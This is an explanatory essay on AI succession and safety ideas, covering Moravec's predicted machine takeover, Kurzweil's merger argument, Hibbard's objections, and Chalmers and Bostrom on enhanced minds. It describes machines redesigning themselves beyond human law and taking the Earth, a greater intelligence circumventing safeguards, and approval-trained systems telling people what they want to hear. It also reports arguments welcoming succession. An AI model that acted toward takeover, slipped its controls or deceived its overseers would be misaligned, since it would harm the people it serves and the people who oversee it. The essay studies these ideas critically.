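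Moravec called these orphaned companies and the human emigrants "Exes". The companies' built-in laws would seldom apply so far from people, and would matter less as the companies redesigned themselves. The former humans would never have had such laws. Exes would trade, merge and specialise. Neighbours would probably eat any Ex that failed to keep up, then reuse its materials and useful thoughts. He expected this to be a routine fate for humans who left Earth too late. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, like "Faust soliciting bids for his soul".

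Exile therefore only postpones the danger. Moravec wrote that the space frontier would develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", so the most powerful minds would emerge where human law could not reach them. He suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but did not expect it to hold for ever, because the machines in space would eventually want the Earth for their own purposes. He told Platt that humanity would not last long under those conditions, but that "the takeover will be swift and painless".

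Platt explained the optimism by saying that the machines would be too advanced for people to realize what had happened to them. That might spare people some fear, but it also means that nobody would ask for their consent. Moravec thought people would have a choice, since they could decide whether to buy a robot that cleaned the house, then whether to upgrade to one that learned, and so on. But someone who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to the end of humanity, and the takeover would also affect people who never bought one.

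Moravec also took comfort in the idea that the machines would bring people back. He expected them to be interested in their ancestors and to have enough computing power to reconstruct human society by tracing atomic events backward in time. The British mathematician Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, called this "a total misconception". He wrote that no increase in computer power would make it possible, and that nobody could know the present physical state accurately enough. Machines could still record the people they found alive. Moravec joked to Platt that they might save space by leaving out whatever the machines decided was not important.

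### Would the heirs keep human values?

Moravec's position depends on the machines really being humanity's heirs. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), he justified calling them children by saying that they would grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values". Machines certainly come from people and can learn human skills, but they could do so without sharing human goals, just as a burglar may learn a locksmith's skills without wanting what the locksmith wants.

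Human children usually pick up some of their parents' values, partly because they already share traits with them such as hunger, pain, affection and a need for company. Moravec's robots would start without these. In his 1994 essay, conditioning modules define what a robot likes and dislikes. One module might discourage collisions, and another might reward finishing quickly. The robot's values therefore depend on what its designers reward, and what it learns from people is mostly how to get more of that reward.

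Moravec gave Platt the example of a robot that is careful with a valuable object because its owner would be angry if it broke. The robot has to understand the owner's anger, but it does not have to care about the owner. Moravec told Blair that a robot that could estimate what made its owner happy, and adjust its behaviour accordingly, would have something like love. That could be true of a robot whose conditioning rewards the owner's happiness, but the robot companies in his scenario use the same understanding to sell things. Today's language models have learned far more about human values than any machine he knew, by reading what people write, but their developers still have to train them further to act on those values.

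Even if the first machines shared human values, their descendants might not. Moravec thought each Ex might have a constitution of basic principles that it rarely changed, while it redesigned everything else. The constitutions that worked better would spread. He expected decent Exes to do well, because superintelligent Exes could remember the conduct of billions of others, while a human can keep track of only about two hundred, so cheaters would find few partners.

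Reputation is a good reason to deal honestly with anyone who has something to offer, but a weak reason to look after people, who by that stage would have nothing to trade. An Ex could keep every promise it made to other Exes and still take the Earth apart, as long as the other Exes did not object.

Caring for people would also leave an Ex with fewer resources for its own growth. Suppose two kinds of Ex begin in equal numbers, and one grows 1 per cent more slowly in each generation because it leaves some resources for humanity. After 100 generations it would make up about 27 per cent of the total, and after 500 less than 1 per cent. The decline would stop if the others agreed to protect humanity too, or if kindness brought an advantage that offset the slower growth. But Moravec proposed no such agreement, and he wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter". On his account,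 people have good reason to expect that their descendants will be capable, but much less reason to expect affection from them.

Moravec had an answer that does not depend on human values surviving. He insisted to Platt that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the previous one. But children do not normally take over by killing their parents, and when the parents die, other humans remain to carry on what they cared about. Moravec's comparison works best for a slow change in which people die naturally and choose machines instead of children. It does not fit the sudden takeover he predicted in the same conversation.

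### Weizenbaum and Penrose

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. He had also accused Moravec of seeking a "final solution to the question of humanity". He explained the charge in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Bernhard Pörksen first published in German in 2000. He saw in both Moravec and the Nazis a contempt for human beings as they are and the fantasy of a perfect new man who must be created at all costs, though he did not think Moravec was a Nazi. The Nazis had helped make murder acceptable by describing Jews as vermin. Weizenbaum feared that describing people as nothing more than information-processing machines would make their replacement seem bearable.

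The comparison is unfair to Moravec in one way, because he proposed no violence and wanted everyone to have a long and comfortable retirement. But Weizenbaum feared damage to how people thought of each other before any such machines arrived, and that fear did not depend on Moravec's intentions or on whether the robots would ever work. He thought it pointless to argue about feasibility and expected such machines only after many generations, if at all.

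He also made a simpler objection that bears on inheritance. Every person is the result of a particular history, he said, and a machine that looked and moved exactly like a human being would still be different because its history was different. Such a machine might still share human values, since people with very different histories sometimes share values. But his objection counts against Moravec's assumption that machines would be "ourselves" because people had made them.

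Moravec told critics who called his future inhuman that the machines would be "a continuation of us". When Platt asked about people who did not welcome relentless progress, Moravec said they would get used to it and ought to enjoy the astronomical wealth.

Penrose mainly objected that Moravec treated a disputed view of the mind as settled. Penrose distinguished three views. Moravec held the first, that thinking is computation and that any computer running the right program would be conscious. The second, which Penrose associated with the philosopher John Searle, is that a computer could imitate everything a brain does without being conscious. Penrose favoured the third, that conscious thought involves physical processes no computer can imitate. On this view, machines would never gain real understanding and people would stay in charge.

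The second possibility is the worst for anyone who welcomes succession, because it leads to the world of unconscious machines that Good had valued at zero. Penrose warned of a planet ruled by "insentient robots". He also saw a danger in Moravec's proposal for mind uploading, in which a robot surgeon gradually replaces a conscious patient's brain and lets the patient check at each step that nothing has changed. Penrose thought that patients might fail to notice small losses, and that they would become even less able to notice as their awareness shrank. They would then keep reporting that nothing had changed until no consciousness was left.

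Moravec rejected the view that machines must remain subordinate to people in thought. *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995) imagines a future in which robots fond of Penrose keep him alive to go on arguing with him. Penrose had claimed that for any robot's system of proof there is a true statement that people can recognise and the robot cannot. A robot replies with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence". If Penrose believes it, he makes a mistake, so the robot can see that it is true while Penrose cannot consistently accept it. The reply neatly applies Penrose's argument to Penrose himself, and machines have since proved theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove, which makes it hard to maintain that machines must remain subordinate.

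But that leaves the second possibility, that machines are brilliant and feel nothing. Moravec told Platt that if a robot claims to be conscious and seems to be, nobody can prove that it is not, but nobody could prove that it is, either. That uncertainty is a fair reason to treat a robot politely, but a poor reason to let robots replace everyone.

Penrose raised one more objection, which Moravec did not address in his satire. Biological evolution has operated for billions of years, and Penrose found it almost inconceivable that anyone could ever trust a new evolution among computer programs, outside human control. Moravec largely agreed that humans would not control it, but he had more confidence in the result.

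### Who expects succession now, and who wants it

The best-known defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he quoted Moravec's advice to bow out. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable for four reasons: no single authority can speak for humanity and decide what happens, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

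Each step behind this prediction is open to doubt. Governments that disagree about most things have still limited some dangerous technologies, and intelligent beings do not always end up with power over others. Even a sound prediction would not show that succession is good, so Sutton argues for that separately. In the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, he describes AI as the next big step in the development of the universe and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

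Sutton differs from Moravec about the short run. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and he warns that machines held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as successors. Moravec was content to keep superior machines in bondage for as long as it lasted. Sutton takes the machines' interests more seriously, but he gives up the controls meant to protect people while they were still around.

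Larry Page, a founder of Google, and Elon Musk reportedly quarrelled over whether machines should succeed humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was present, described the quarrel in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring human beings over it. The story comes from Tegmark and Musk, and Page has not explained his view in detail in public. Musk expects succession but does not want it. In 2014 he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" (a small program whose only function is to start a larger one) for digital superintelligence, and in 2025 he wrote that it increasingly looked as if they were.

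The charge of speciesism has some force against anyone who thinks a mind matters less merely because it is not human, but people can object to being replaced without believing that. They have lives, families and plans, and a conscious machine would not be entitled to take these away just because it had equal moral worth, any more than one person is entitled to take another's house because they are moral equals.

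Moravec wrote in 1993 that humanity might be said to have produced "a worthy successor". Daniel Faggella, an American writer and podcaster, uses the same phrase for a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. In his interview series, whose guests include Sutton, he asks researchers what kind of mind should come after humanity. Faggella would welcome a worthy successor, but would regard an unconscious machine that wiped out humanity as a disaster. His standard is stricter than Moravec's, which any machine made by humans could meet. It would also be very hard to apply, since nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a machine is conscious, and people could not easily reverse a mistake.

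Robin Hanson defended the family comparison in a 2023 essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of a future with different values, and that biological descendants would also differ greatly from people today. If we would not hold back our great-grandchildren to keep them like us, he sees little reason to hold back machines. He is less enthusiastic than Sutton, and is mainly predicting large changes and asking people to be less hostile to them.

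Hanson is right that stopping AI would not preserve today's values forever. But human values change while people are alive to argue about the changes, and each new generation still has human needs. Machines might change much faster and have different needs from the start. Hanson's argument is most persuasive if the change is slow and people keep a secure place in it, but Moravec expected neither to last.

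Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction, rejects succession even if the successors turn out well. Torres distinguishes between the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not anything replaces it, and its disappearance without successors. People who say they want to prevent extinction may mean only the second, and so be content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear if it leaves successors. In articles published in 2025, Torres called this view "pro-extinctionism" and argued that it had become influential in Silicon Valley. The label is harsh on those who merely predict succession, but it fits what Moravec described, since he expected the human race to end and hoped that its machines would remember it.

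## How did Ray Kurzweil expect merging with machines to make AI safe?

Ray Kurzweil expected AI to be safe because it would become part of people. He argued that if machines extend human minds from the inside, they will have human values, and humanity will never have to face a separate superintelligence. He also thought people had no better protection, since an AI more intelligent than its designers would get around any technical safeguard they built.

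Kurzweil's forecast is closer to Moravec's than it may appear. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected nonbiological intelligence to predominate soon after the merger and a "postbiological" era to follow. He doesn't call this the end of humanity, partly because he counts any machine intelligence that comes from human civilisation as "still human". Moravec's robots would also be human by that standard. Merger can protect people only if they themselves continue to think, using the machines, and to decide what the machines do.

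### Why he thought technical defences would fail

Kurzweil worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and "strong AI", his term for AI at or above the human level. He expected each of these technologies to supply the defence against the one before. In the 2020s, nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, would destroy engineered viruses. But a nanobot that copied itself without limit would be a worse threat than any virus. He calculated that copies doubling every hundred seconds could consume all living matter after about 130 doublings, or three and a half hours, though they would need weeks to spread around the world. Strong AI would then keep people's defences ahead of hostile nanobots.

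Nothing comes after strong AI to defend people against it. In the questions and answers that accompanied the book, Kurzweil has an imaginary interviewer ask what would protect people from a pathological AI. He replies that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI". The interviewer asks what happens if that one is unfriendly too, and compares the plan to the story in which the world rests on an endless stack of turtles. Kurzweil answers that history shows the more intelligent civilisation prevails, which is little comfort to anyone outside that civilisation.

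Kurzweil based his doubts about technical safeguards on the weakness of a scheme for controlling nanobots. Under the "broadcast architecture", a nanobot must fetch its instructions from a central server every time it copies itself, so whoever runs the server can stop it from replicating. Kurzweil thought a determined human attacker might defeat this scheme, as people had defeated the copy protection on music files. A strong AI would not need human help to do so, and he concluded that "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" designed by a lesser one.

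Kurzweil knew that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, was already working on an alternative to merging, which was to design a machine that would stay friendly to people even if it could redesign itself. Yudkowsky warned that nobody could recall such a machine, so its first design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors". Kurzweil found this work useful for discussion but thought no strategy then available could absolutely ensure that future AI would have human values.

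Kurzweil wanted people to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now, so that the AI which grows out of that society reflects them. He also wanted AI to develop in small steps on an open market, where customers could refuse any step they disliked. He expected that AI would then become "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains", and that "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

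Kurzweil wrote "If this sounds vague, it is", and admitted that the strategy was "certainly not foolproof". He had faulted work on friendly AI for offering no guarantee, but he could not offer one either. If neither approach is certain to work, it makes sense to compare their chances of success, and he did not do so.

Embedding AI in a person also does not guarantee that it will reflect that person's values. An implant in someone's brain can run software that serves its manufacturer. Kurzweil himself described worse cases. A government, an extremist group or one clever individual might put trillions of undetectable nanobots into a water supply, and these could monitor or even control people's thoughts. He also warned that hackers might take over nanobots already in place, and he expected the authorities to have a "legitimate need on occasion" to monitor the software running in people's brains.

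### How the merger would happen

Kurzweil based his dates on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technologies improve exponentially. He estimated in 2005 that the computing available at a given price doubled about every year, or about a thousandfold in ten years. By his estimate, a machine would need 10 quadrillion calculations per second to do everything a brain does, and he expected that much computing to cost about $1,000 by 2020. His estimate of the computing needed is a thousand times Moravec's, but at this rate of growth the difference adds only ten years.

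Kurzweil expected scientists to have effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and engineers to use the same principles to write the software for strong AI. This mattered for safety as well, because someone who understands the brain well enough to copy its methods should also know a good deal about how to connect a machine to it. AI has since become very capable without a model of the whole brain, so engineers still lack much of the knowledge they would need to connect it to one.

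Billions of nanobots would make that connection. They would travel through the capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, and exchange signals with nearby neurons. At first they would keep people healthy and create virtual reality from within the nervous system. Later they would add to people's intelligence and let brains communicate directly with one another.

Kurzweil has since put more emphasis on remote computers. In a 2017 talk, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he compared the merger to the growth of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, about two million years ago. He said that the new neocortex was added on top of the existing hierarchy and made language, music and humour possible, and that a simulated neocortex in the cloud would extend the hierarchy again. The Human Life Review quotes his definition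 from *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), in which people expand their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud" and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

The biological part of the mind would stay as it is while the capacity of the machine part kept doubling. If machines do 1 per cent of a person's thinking in 2030 and their capacity doubles every year, they will do more than half by 2037 and about 99.7 per cent by 2045. The "us" in "it will be us" would by then be almost entirely machine. Kurzweil's argument works only if such a mind keeps the values of the person it started from, but in 2005 he wrote only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential".

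### The years before the merger

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had first predicted human-level AI between the early 2020s and the late 2030s, then settled on 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The prediction alarmed people at Stanford, who held a conference where the experts' consensus was that it would take hundreds of years, and a quarter of them thought it would never happen. The consensus had fallen to 50 years by a 2006 conference and to between 20 and 30 years by 2017. Kurzweil had kept his date, and he said a growing number of people now thought him too conservative. In 2026, his associate Peter Diamandis still used 2029 when advertising an event with Kurzweil in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*.

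The two famous dates have stayed the same, but the steps between them have moved.

| Event | Forecast in 2005 | Forecast in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People have software running in their brains | 2020s | 2030s |
| AI reaches the human level | End of the 2020s | 2029 |
| Most human thinking is nonbiological | "As we get to the 2030s" | "As we get to the late 2030s" |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |

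In 2005, Kurzweil expected people to have begun merging with machines by the time human-level AI arrived. He now expects human-level AI to come first. This is awkward for his argument that merging makes AI safe, because the machines would be separate from people during their first years at the human level, and full merger would still be sixteen years away.

A machine that matched a human brain in 2029 and doubled in capacity every year would have 64 times that capacity by 2035. Kurzweil does not expect people to supervise every improvement. The New Republic's 2024 review *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* quotes his prediction that taking humans out of the loop of AI development "will unlock stunning rates of progress". Customers can hardly refuse each improvement if AI systems are making the improvements themselves, faster than anyone can follow.

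Until the merger, Kurzweil relied on the market, on society's values and on friendly AI systems to defend people against hostile ones. The market discourages some failures, since few people will keep paying for an assistant that insults them or loses their files. It is much worse at stopping a product that pleases its buyer but harms everyone else, or one whose faults appear only after it has become powerful. Relying on friendly AI systems requires somebody to know first how to make them friendly. In an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter on danger, Kurzweil promises that strong AI will help protect people from nanobots. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, adds "Assuming it's on our side", and Kurzweil agrees.

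Kurzweil might reply that the merger has already begun. In 2017 he called smartphones "brain extenders" and said that whether such a device was inside or outside the body was an arbitrary distinction. For many purposes he is right, since looking up a fact on a phone provides much of what an implant would. But the danger comes from AI systems that act on their own, and carrying a phone doesn't give anyone control over them.

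### Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies

If people would be exposed for years, they could also decide not to build the machines until they were ready. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for holding back, and Kurzweil accidentally prompted it. The two met in a bar at Lake Tahoe shortly after Kurzweil finished the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil had been debating machine consciousness with John Searle, who was also at the table, and gave Joy a copy to help him follow the argument. Joy was much more interested in what the book implied about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He asked friends in science and technology whether the forecasts were credible, and was dismayed to learn how close some of these capabilities were.

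Joy published his conclusions in Wired in 2000 under the title "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He called on people to "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". According to Kurzweil, The New York Times counted about ten thousand articles that discussed the piece. The two men debated at many events, where Kurzweil was expected to defend the promise of technology but often spent most of his time defending Joy's view that the dangers were possible.

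Kurzweil replied that nobody could give up a whole field such as nanotechnology without giving up almost all technical progress, because engineers in every industry are making things smaller for their own reasons. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop them, and even that would probably fail. The work would go underground, leaving the least responsible people with most of the expertise, and the scientists who might develop defences would lose their tools. He also thought it wrong to deny treatments to millions of sick people because somebody might misuse the research. Vinge had made a similar point about competition in 1993, but he used it to argue that superintelligence was unavoidable, while Kurzweil thought that continuing the research would make people safer.

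Kurzweil did support what he called fine-grained relinquishment. Researchers would agree not to build machines that could reproduce in the natural environment, except for defensive nanobots and space probes. He also approved of short, well-defined moratoriums like the one on gene splicing in the 1970s, which lasted ten months and ended with safety guidelines agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California. Joy told him that he had never meant to prohibit whole fields. In October 2005 the two wrote a joint article in The New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

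But Kurzweil proposed no fine-grained limit for AI. The rule for nanotechnology forbids one dangerous ability, reproduction in the wild, and allows the rest of the field to continue. A similar rule for AI might forbid systems that redesign themselves without human approval. He could have objected that such a rule is hard to define or enforce, but that would be a different argument from the one about totalitarian government. The argument about driving research underground is also weaker for AI than for biology, because a small laboratory can modify a virus, while training the most powerful AI models requires enormous data centres that are difficult to hide.

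### Bill Hibbard asks which of us

Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin–Madison scientist who had written about making superintelligent machines safe, liked Kurzweil's book but thought it failed on this subject. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) was puzzled that Kurzweil described in detail disasters that genetic engineering and nanobots could cause but none that AI could cause. Hibbard considered AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons or viruses.

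Hibbard answered the claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us by asking, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to merge first, and everyone else later "if they allow it". Without regulation, he thought, people would use AI to continue their military and economic competition, and the gap between winners and losers would grow. Some humans might end up further above others in intelligence than people now are above their pets, while keeping all their competitive instincts. The two groups would then be respected about as unequally as humans and pets are today. Hibbard thought the public should be told this and decide whether they wanted it. He was encouraged that Kurzweil had quoted Leon Fuerth, national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, who warned that most Americans would not sit still while an elite uploaded itself into paradise.

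Kurzweil's general answer to worries about inequality was that new technologies are expensive at first, when they work badly, and become cheap by the time they work well, as mobile phones did. In 2005 a product took about a decade to spread from rich early buyers to nearly everyone, and he expected this to fall to two or three years by about 2025.

This is a good answer for phones, because a late buyer gets the same phone and has lost little by waiting. Intelligence is different if its power doubles every year. People two or three years behind would always have between a quarter and an eighth of the leaders' machine intelligence, and people a decade behind would have about a thousandth. The leaders could also use their advantage to decide what the others were allowed to buy. Kurzweil's falling prices would make everyone more intelligent but would not remove the inequality that Hibbard feared.

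Hibbard next asked why anyone should trust an open market with such a technology. He argued that by Kurzweil's reasoning, nuclear weapons also reflect our values and need no regulation, because people build and control them. Hibbard was sure that Kurzweil did not believe this, and pointed to the article on the influenza genome, in which Kurzweil and Joy had preferred secrecy to openness. Hibbard thought democracies should manage AI as they manage other dangerous technologies, under rules they agree on together and try to extend to other countries. In his reply to critics, Kurzweil had discussed whether government regulation would slow technology down, but not whether governments should regulate AI.

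Kurzweil can fairly say that governments are not obviously safer owners of AI than companies, and that a secret programme has fewer people watching for mistakes. These are reasons to make regulation public and accountable, but they don't show that an unregulated market is safe.

Hibbard's third objection addresses Kurzweil's central claim, that no technical strategy could work because a greater intelligence would always get round the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard answered that designers could avoid the problem by building a machine that does not want to get round its safeguards. An experienced accountant may know many ways to steal from an employer and not want to use any of them. Kurzweil had shown at most that people could not hold a superintelligence that wanted to escape, and had not shown that every superintelligence must want to.

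Kurzweil's own strategy depended on Hibbard being right about this. Kurzweil wanted AI that reflects human values, and such an AI is safe because it does not want to harm people, not because anything prevents it. The two agreed on that aim but disagreed about whether designers should deliberately build those values in or leave the job to culture, customers and the merger. Hibbard's plan is harder than he made it sound, because designers would have to know how to control what a machine wants, but they can at least work on that before nanobots exist.

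Hibbard also knew that some people would build machines without such values. He wanted governments to put resources into AI systems that followed the rules and could help find and eliminate systems that broke them. He noted that this was very similar to Kurzweil's plan for nanotechnology. Hibbard's plan has the same weakness, since the compliant systems must stay ahead of the others.

### Whether alignment became part of his answer

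Since 2005, alignment research has become a modest part of Kurzweil's answer. In a 2014 essay for TIME, he responded to warnings about AI from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking without mentioning nanobots. He wrote that films show one or two groups fighting over "the AI", whereas real AI was already in one or two billion hands. He took comfort from the long decline in violence that the psychologist Steven Pinker had described, and from the Asilomar guidelines for biotechnology, which in his view had prevented any significant problem for 39 years. He did not expect human-level AI until 2029, so he thought people had time to devise ethical standards.

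For AI itself, he said developers could clearly define each program's mission and build in "encrypted safeguards to prevent unauthorized uses". Encryption may stop a thief from using an AI system, but it does nothing about a system whose own goals are wrong. Kurzweil had explained in 2005 why an intelligent machine would overcome such barriers. In 2014 he did not say what had changed his mind, or whether he meant the safeguards to stop people rather than machines.

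Ten years later, Kurzweil (2024) wrote much more directly about the machines' goals. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he urged people to focus on making AI systems "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing". He had attended a 2017 conference at Asilomar that drew up principles for AI, and he praised several of them. One is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Another is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

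Kurzweil doubted that explanations would be enough. He wrote that if a program played the board game Go far better than any human, even the best player in the world would not entirely understand its moves when it explained them, and that the same would be true of most decisions by a superintelligence. He therefore considered research on "eliciting latent knowledge" promising. Developers often train a system by rewarding answers that people approve of, so the system may learn to tell people what they want to hear even when it has information that they lack. Researchers are looking for ways to make it report all the relevant information it has.

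This is the only technical alignment method Kurzweil names in the essay. It would help people supervise a machine more intelligent than themselves, which he had thought no purely technical strategy could do. But even if the machine truthfully described a dangerous plan, people would still need to understand the answer and have the power to stop it.

He also became less sure of the merger argument. In 2024 he repeated that customers would have to accept each step towards superintelligence and that AI "will *be* us", but he now called this "one hopeful argument" and added that it was true "in an important sense". He warned that military powers would have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and might neglect alignment. He also conceded that AI and related methods "will enhance our intelligence regardless of our values". If so, merging with AI could make a cruel person more capable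 but no kinder. Kurzweil's remedy was to distribute AI widely, so that its effects would reflect the values of humanity as a whole.

Merger even complicated one common safeguard, the promise by governments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Kurzweil asked what "human" would mean once officers and presidents did most of their thinking with nonbiological systems. He turned to alignment because he thought the distinction between humans and AI was too unstable to build safety on. In 2005 he had argued that the disappearance of this distinction would keep people safe.

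Even so, he put improving human governance and social institutions ahead of alignment research, calling it in 2014 and again in 2024 the most important way to keep AI safe. He welcomed the declaration on AI safety that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the European Union's AI Act, though he expected early regulation to contain mistakes. These views bring him closer to Hibbard's position, but Kurzweil still thought it very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI ability.

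Kurzweil has done less to answer Hibbard's question about who merges first. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he holds a dialogue with Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, complained that when Cassandra asks who will control the technology and how people will share it, Kurzweil treats these questions as technical problems. Sarosiek expected access to remain with a privileged few, and feared that states or companies with access to people's neural data might monitor or even rewrite their experience. The New Republic likewise criticised Kurzweil's lack of suspicion towards governments and corporations.

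The same review quotes Kurzweil on another benefit he expects from merger. Once people have backed up their brains on a better digital medium, he writes, "our behaviors can align with our values". He means that people could overcome the failings of their biology. Someone who wants to be patient, for example, might stop losing their temper. That would be welcome, but it would help others only if the person's values were good.

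In his latest statements, Kurzweil has returned to the idea of merging with AI and named no alignment method. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reported on his October 2025 lecture at MIT, where he predicted that in the 2030s molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through the capillaries and connect it to the cloud, "like having a phone, but in your brain". He expected people to have fully merged with AI by 2045 and expanded their intelligence a millionfold. He called the threats from AI real and said people were taking them seriously, but he was confident that "we are not doomed to fail".

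In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* printed Kurzweil's view on whether people should merge their brains with AI, and identified him as an adviser to Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. He said of machine intelligence, "It did not come from Mars. We created that", and called it a way for people to expand who they are. He had used the same image in 2017. AI's human origin does not make it safe, since people also created nuclear weapons, as Hibbard had pointed out in 2005.

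## Would an enhanced or merged mind be safer than a designed one?

An enhanced human mind would probably start out safer than a designed one, because it would already care about most of the things people care about. But it might not stay safer, because each further change to the brain could alter its values. Once a machine did most of the thinking, the mind would be only as safe as the machine's goals. Vinge hoped that human values would last through the change, and Kurzweil relied on it.

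### Starting with human values

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished "human-based AI", which begins with a person and enhances or uploads them, from AI that people design from scratch. A human-based system would probably keep the person's basic values, which for Chalmers include goals, desires and preferences. It could therefore lead to a world that broadly suits people even if nobody had written those values down.

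Writing down the values a designed mind should have is hard because leaving one out can be as bad as getting one wrong. Chalmers imagines a superintelligence that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence. People could not expect to survive such a system in the long run. An enhanced person would start without such gaps. Someone who loves their children, for example, does not need to be told to spare them while searching for a cure for cancer.

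Nick Bostrom calls this approach "augmentation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It starts with a creature whose motives are already good and makes it more intelligent. Bostrom also considers three other ways to give a superintelligence good motives: specifying them directly, making the machine want only a narrow task, and giving it a procedure for working out what people would want if they thought about it for long enough. According to *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, uploads would probably have human desires "at least at the start".

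In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher noted that augmentation may look attractive if the other methods prove too difficult. But it is available only if superintelligence is reached by enhancing a human being rather than by designing AI. Chalmers thought designed AI might well come first, and that it was probably unrealistic to deter all research on AI that isn't based on humans. So even if human-based minds are safer, people may not get to choose them.

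Another benefit, Chalmers thought, was that people might themselves survive in enhanced or uploaded form instead of watching other minds take over. He thought this made a good case in terms of human self-interest, but he was less sure about the moral case, because someone might prefer to create an objectively better species.

The argument also assumes too quickly that minds with the same values want the same outcome. Two people who want the same house share a value, but they quarrel because each wants to own it. In an example from Chalmers, uploads keep the ordinary human desire for self-preservation and therefore care more about uploads than about people with biological brains. An enhanced parent might love their own children as much as ever and care little about anyone else's. A designed mind could in principle have no self-interest, though nobody should assume that it would.

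### Drives that came from competition

Moravec said in 1999 that "people can't be trusted". He thought designers could build robots to obey the law, but nobody builds a human being that way. Vinge had raised a similar worry about minds that evolved for fighting, and more intelligence would give them more ways to win. Danaher remarks that augmenting a Florence Nightingale might be wonderful, but augmenting a Hitler might be nightmarish.

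Ordinary people behave well partly because others can stop them from behaving badly. An employer who would like to cheat the staff faces courts, unions and newspapers run by people of about the same ability. A large enhancement might remove that check without making the person's character any worse.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement and favours it, lists some of its possible dangers in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. In one, he imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. This need not do much harm if the child also gains an adult's self-control, but it would be a disaster otherwise. Enhancement might similarly raise IQ without raising wisdom, because researchers can measure IQ fairly easily and wisdom hardly at all. He does not endorse every danger on his list, and in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) he wrote that he had always taken for granted that increasing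 humanity's brainpower is good.

The best reply is that evolution also gave people sympathy, shame and a sense of fairness, which a designed mind would have only if somebody built them in. Chalmers adds that human imperfections are at least ones "that we understand well". Societies have had thousands of years to learn how greed and ambition work, but nearly all that experience is with people whose abilities were close to everyone else's.

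Moravec's contrast also assumes that designers can build a powerful machine that reliably obeys the law, which is a large part of building aligned AI. Robin Hanson has likewise argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replied that a much more powerful system with different values would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Moravec would have a good answer to this if he could build the obedience in, but otherwise his robots would be no more trustworthy than the enhanced people he feared.

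A designed mind would not necessarily escape the effects of competition either. Chalmers pointed out that if developers bred AI systems by letting the best reproducers survive, the resulting systems would be unlikely to defer to another species. Companies that keep whichever systems win the most customers apply a milder pressure of the same kind. This objection counts against some designed AI too, although designers can try to avoid such pressures, whereas evolution has already shaped the human brain.

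Enhancement might improve people's motives as well as their intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy report proposals to combine the two, so that people become more cooperative as their power to do harm grows. This might work for modest aims such as reducing violent impulses. But someone would have to decide what counts as a better motive and how much of it a person should have. That brings back the problem of specifying values, which enhancement was supposed to avoid.

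A more hopeful possibility is that greater intelligence improves values by itself. Chalmers contrasts David Hume, who thought that a being could want anything however rational it was, with Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. On Kant's view, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. Even if Kant was right, this would not favour enhancement over designed AI, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would become moral too.

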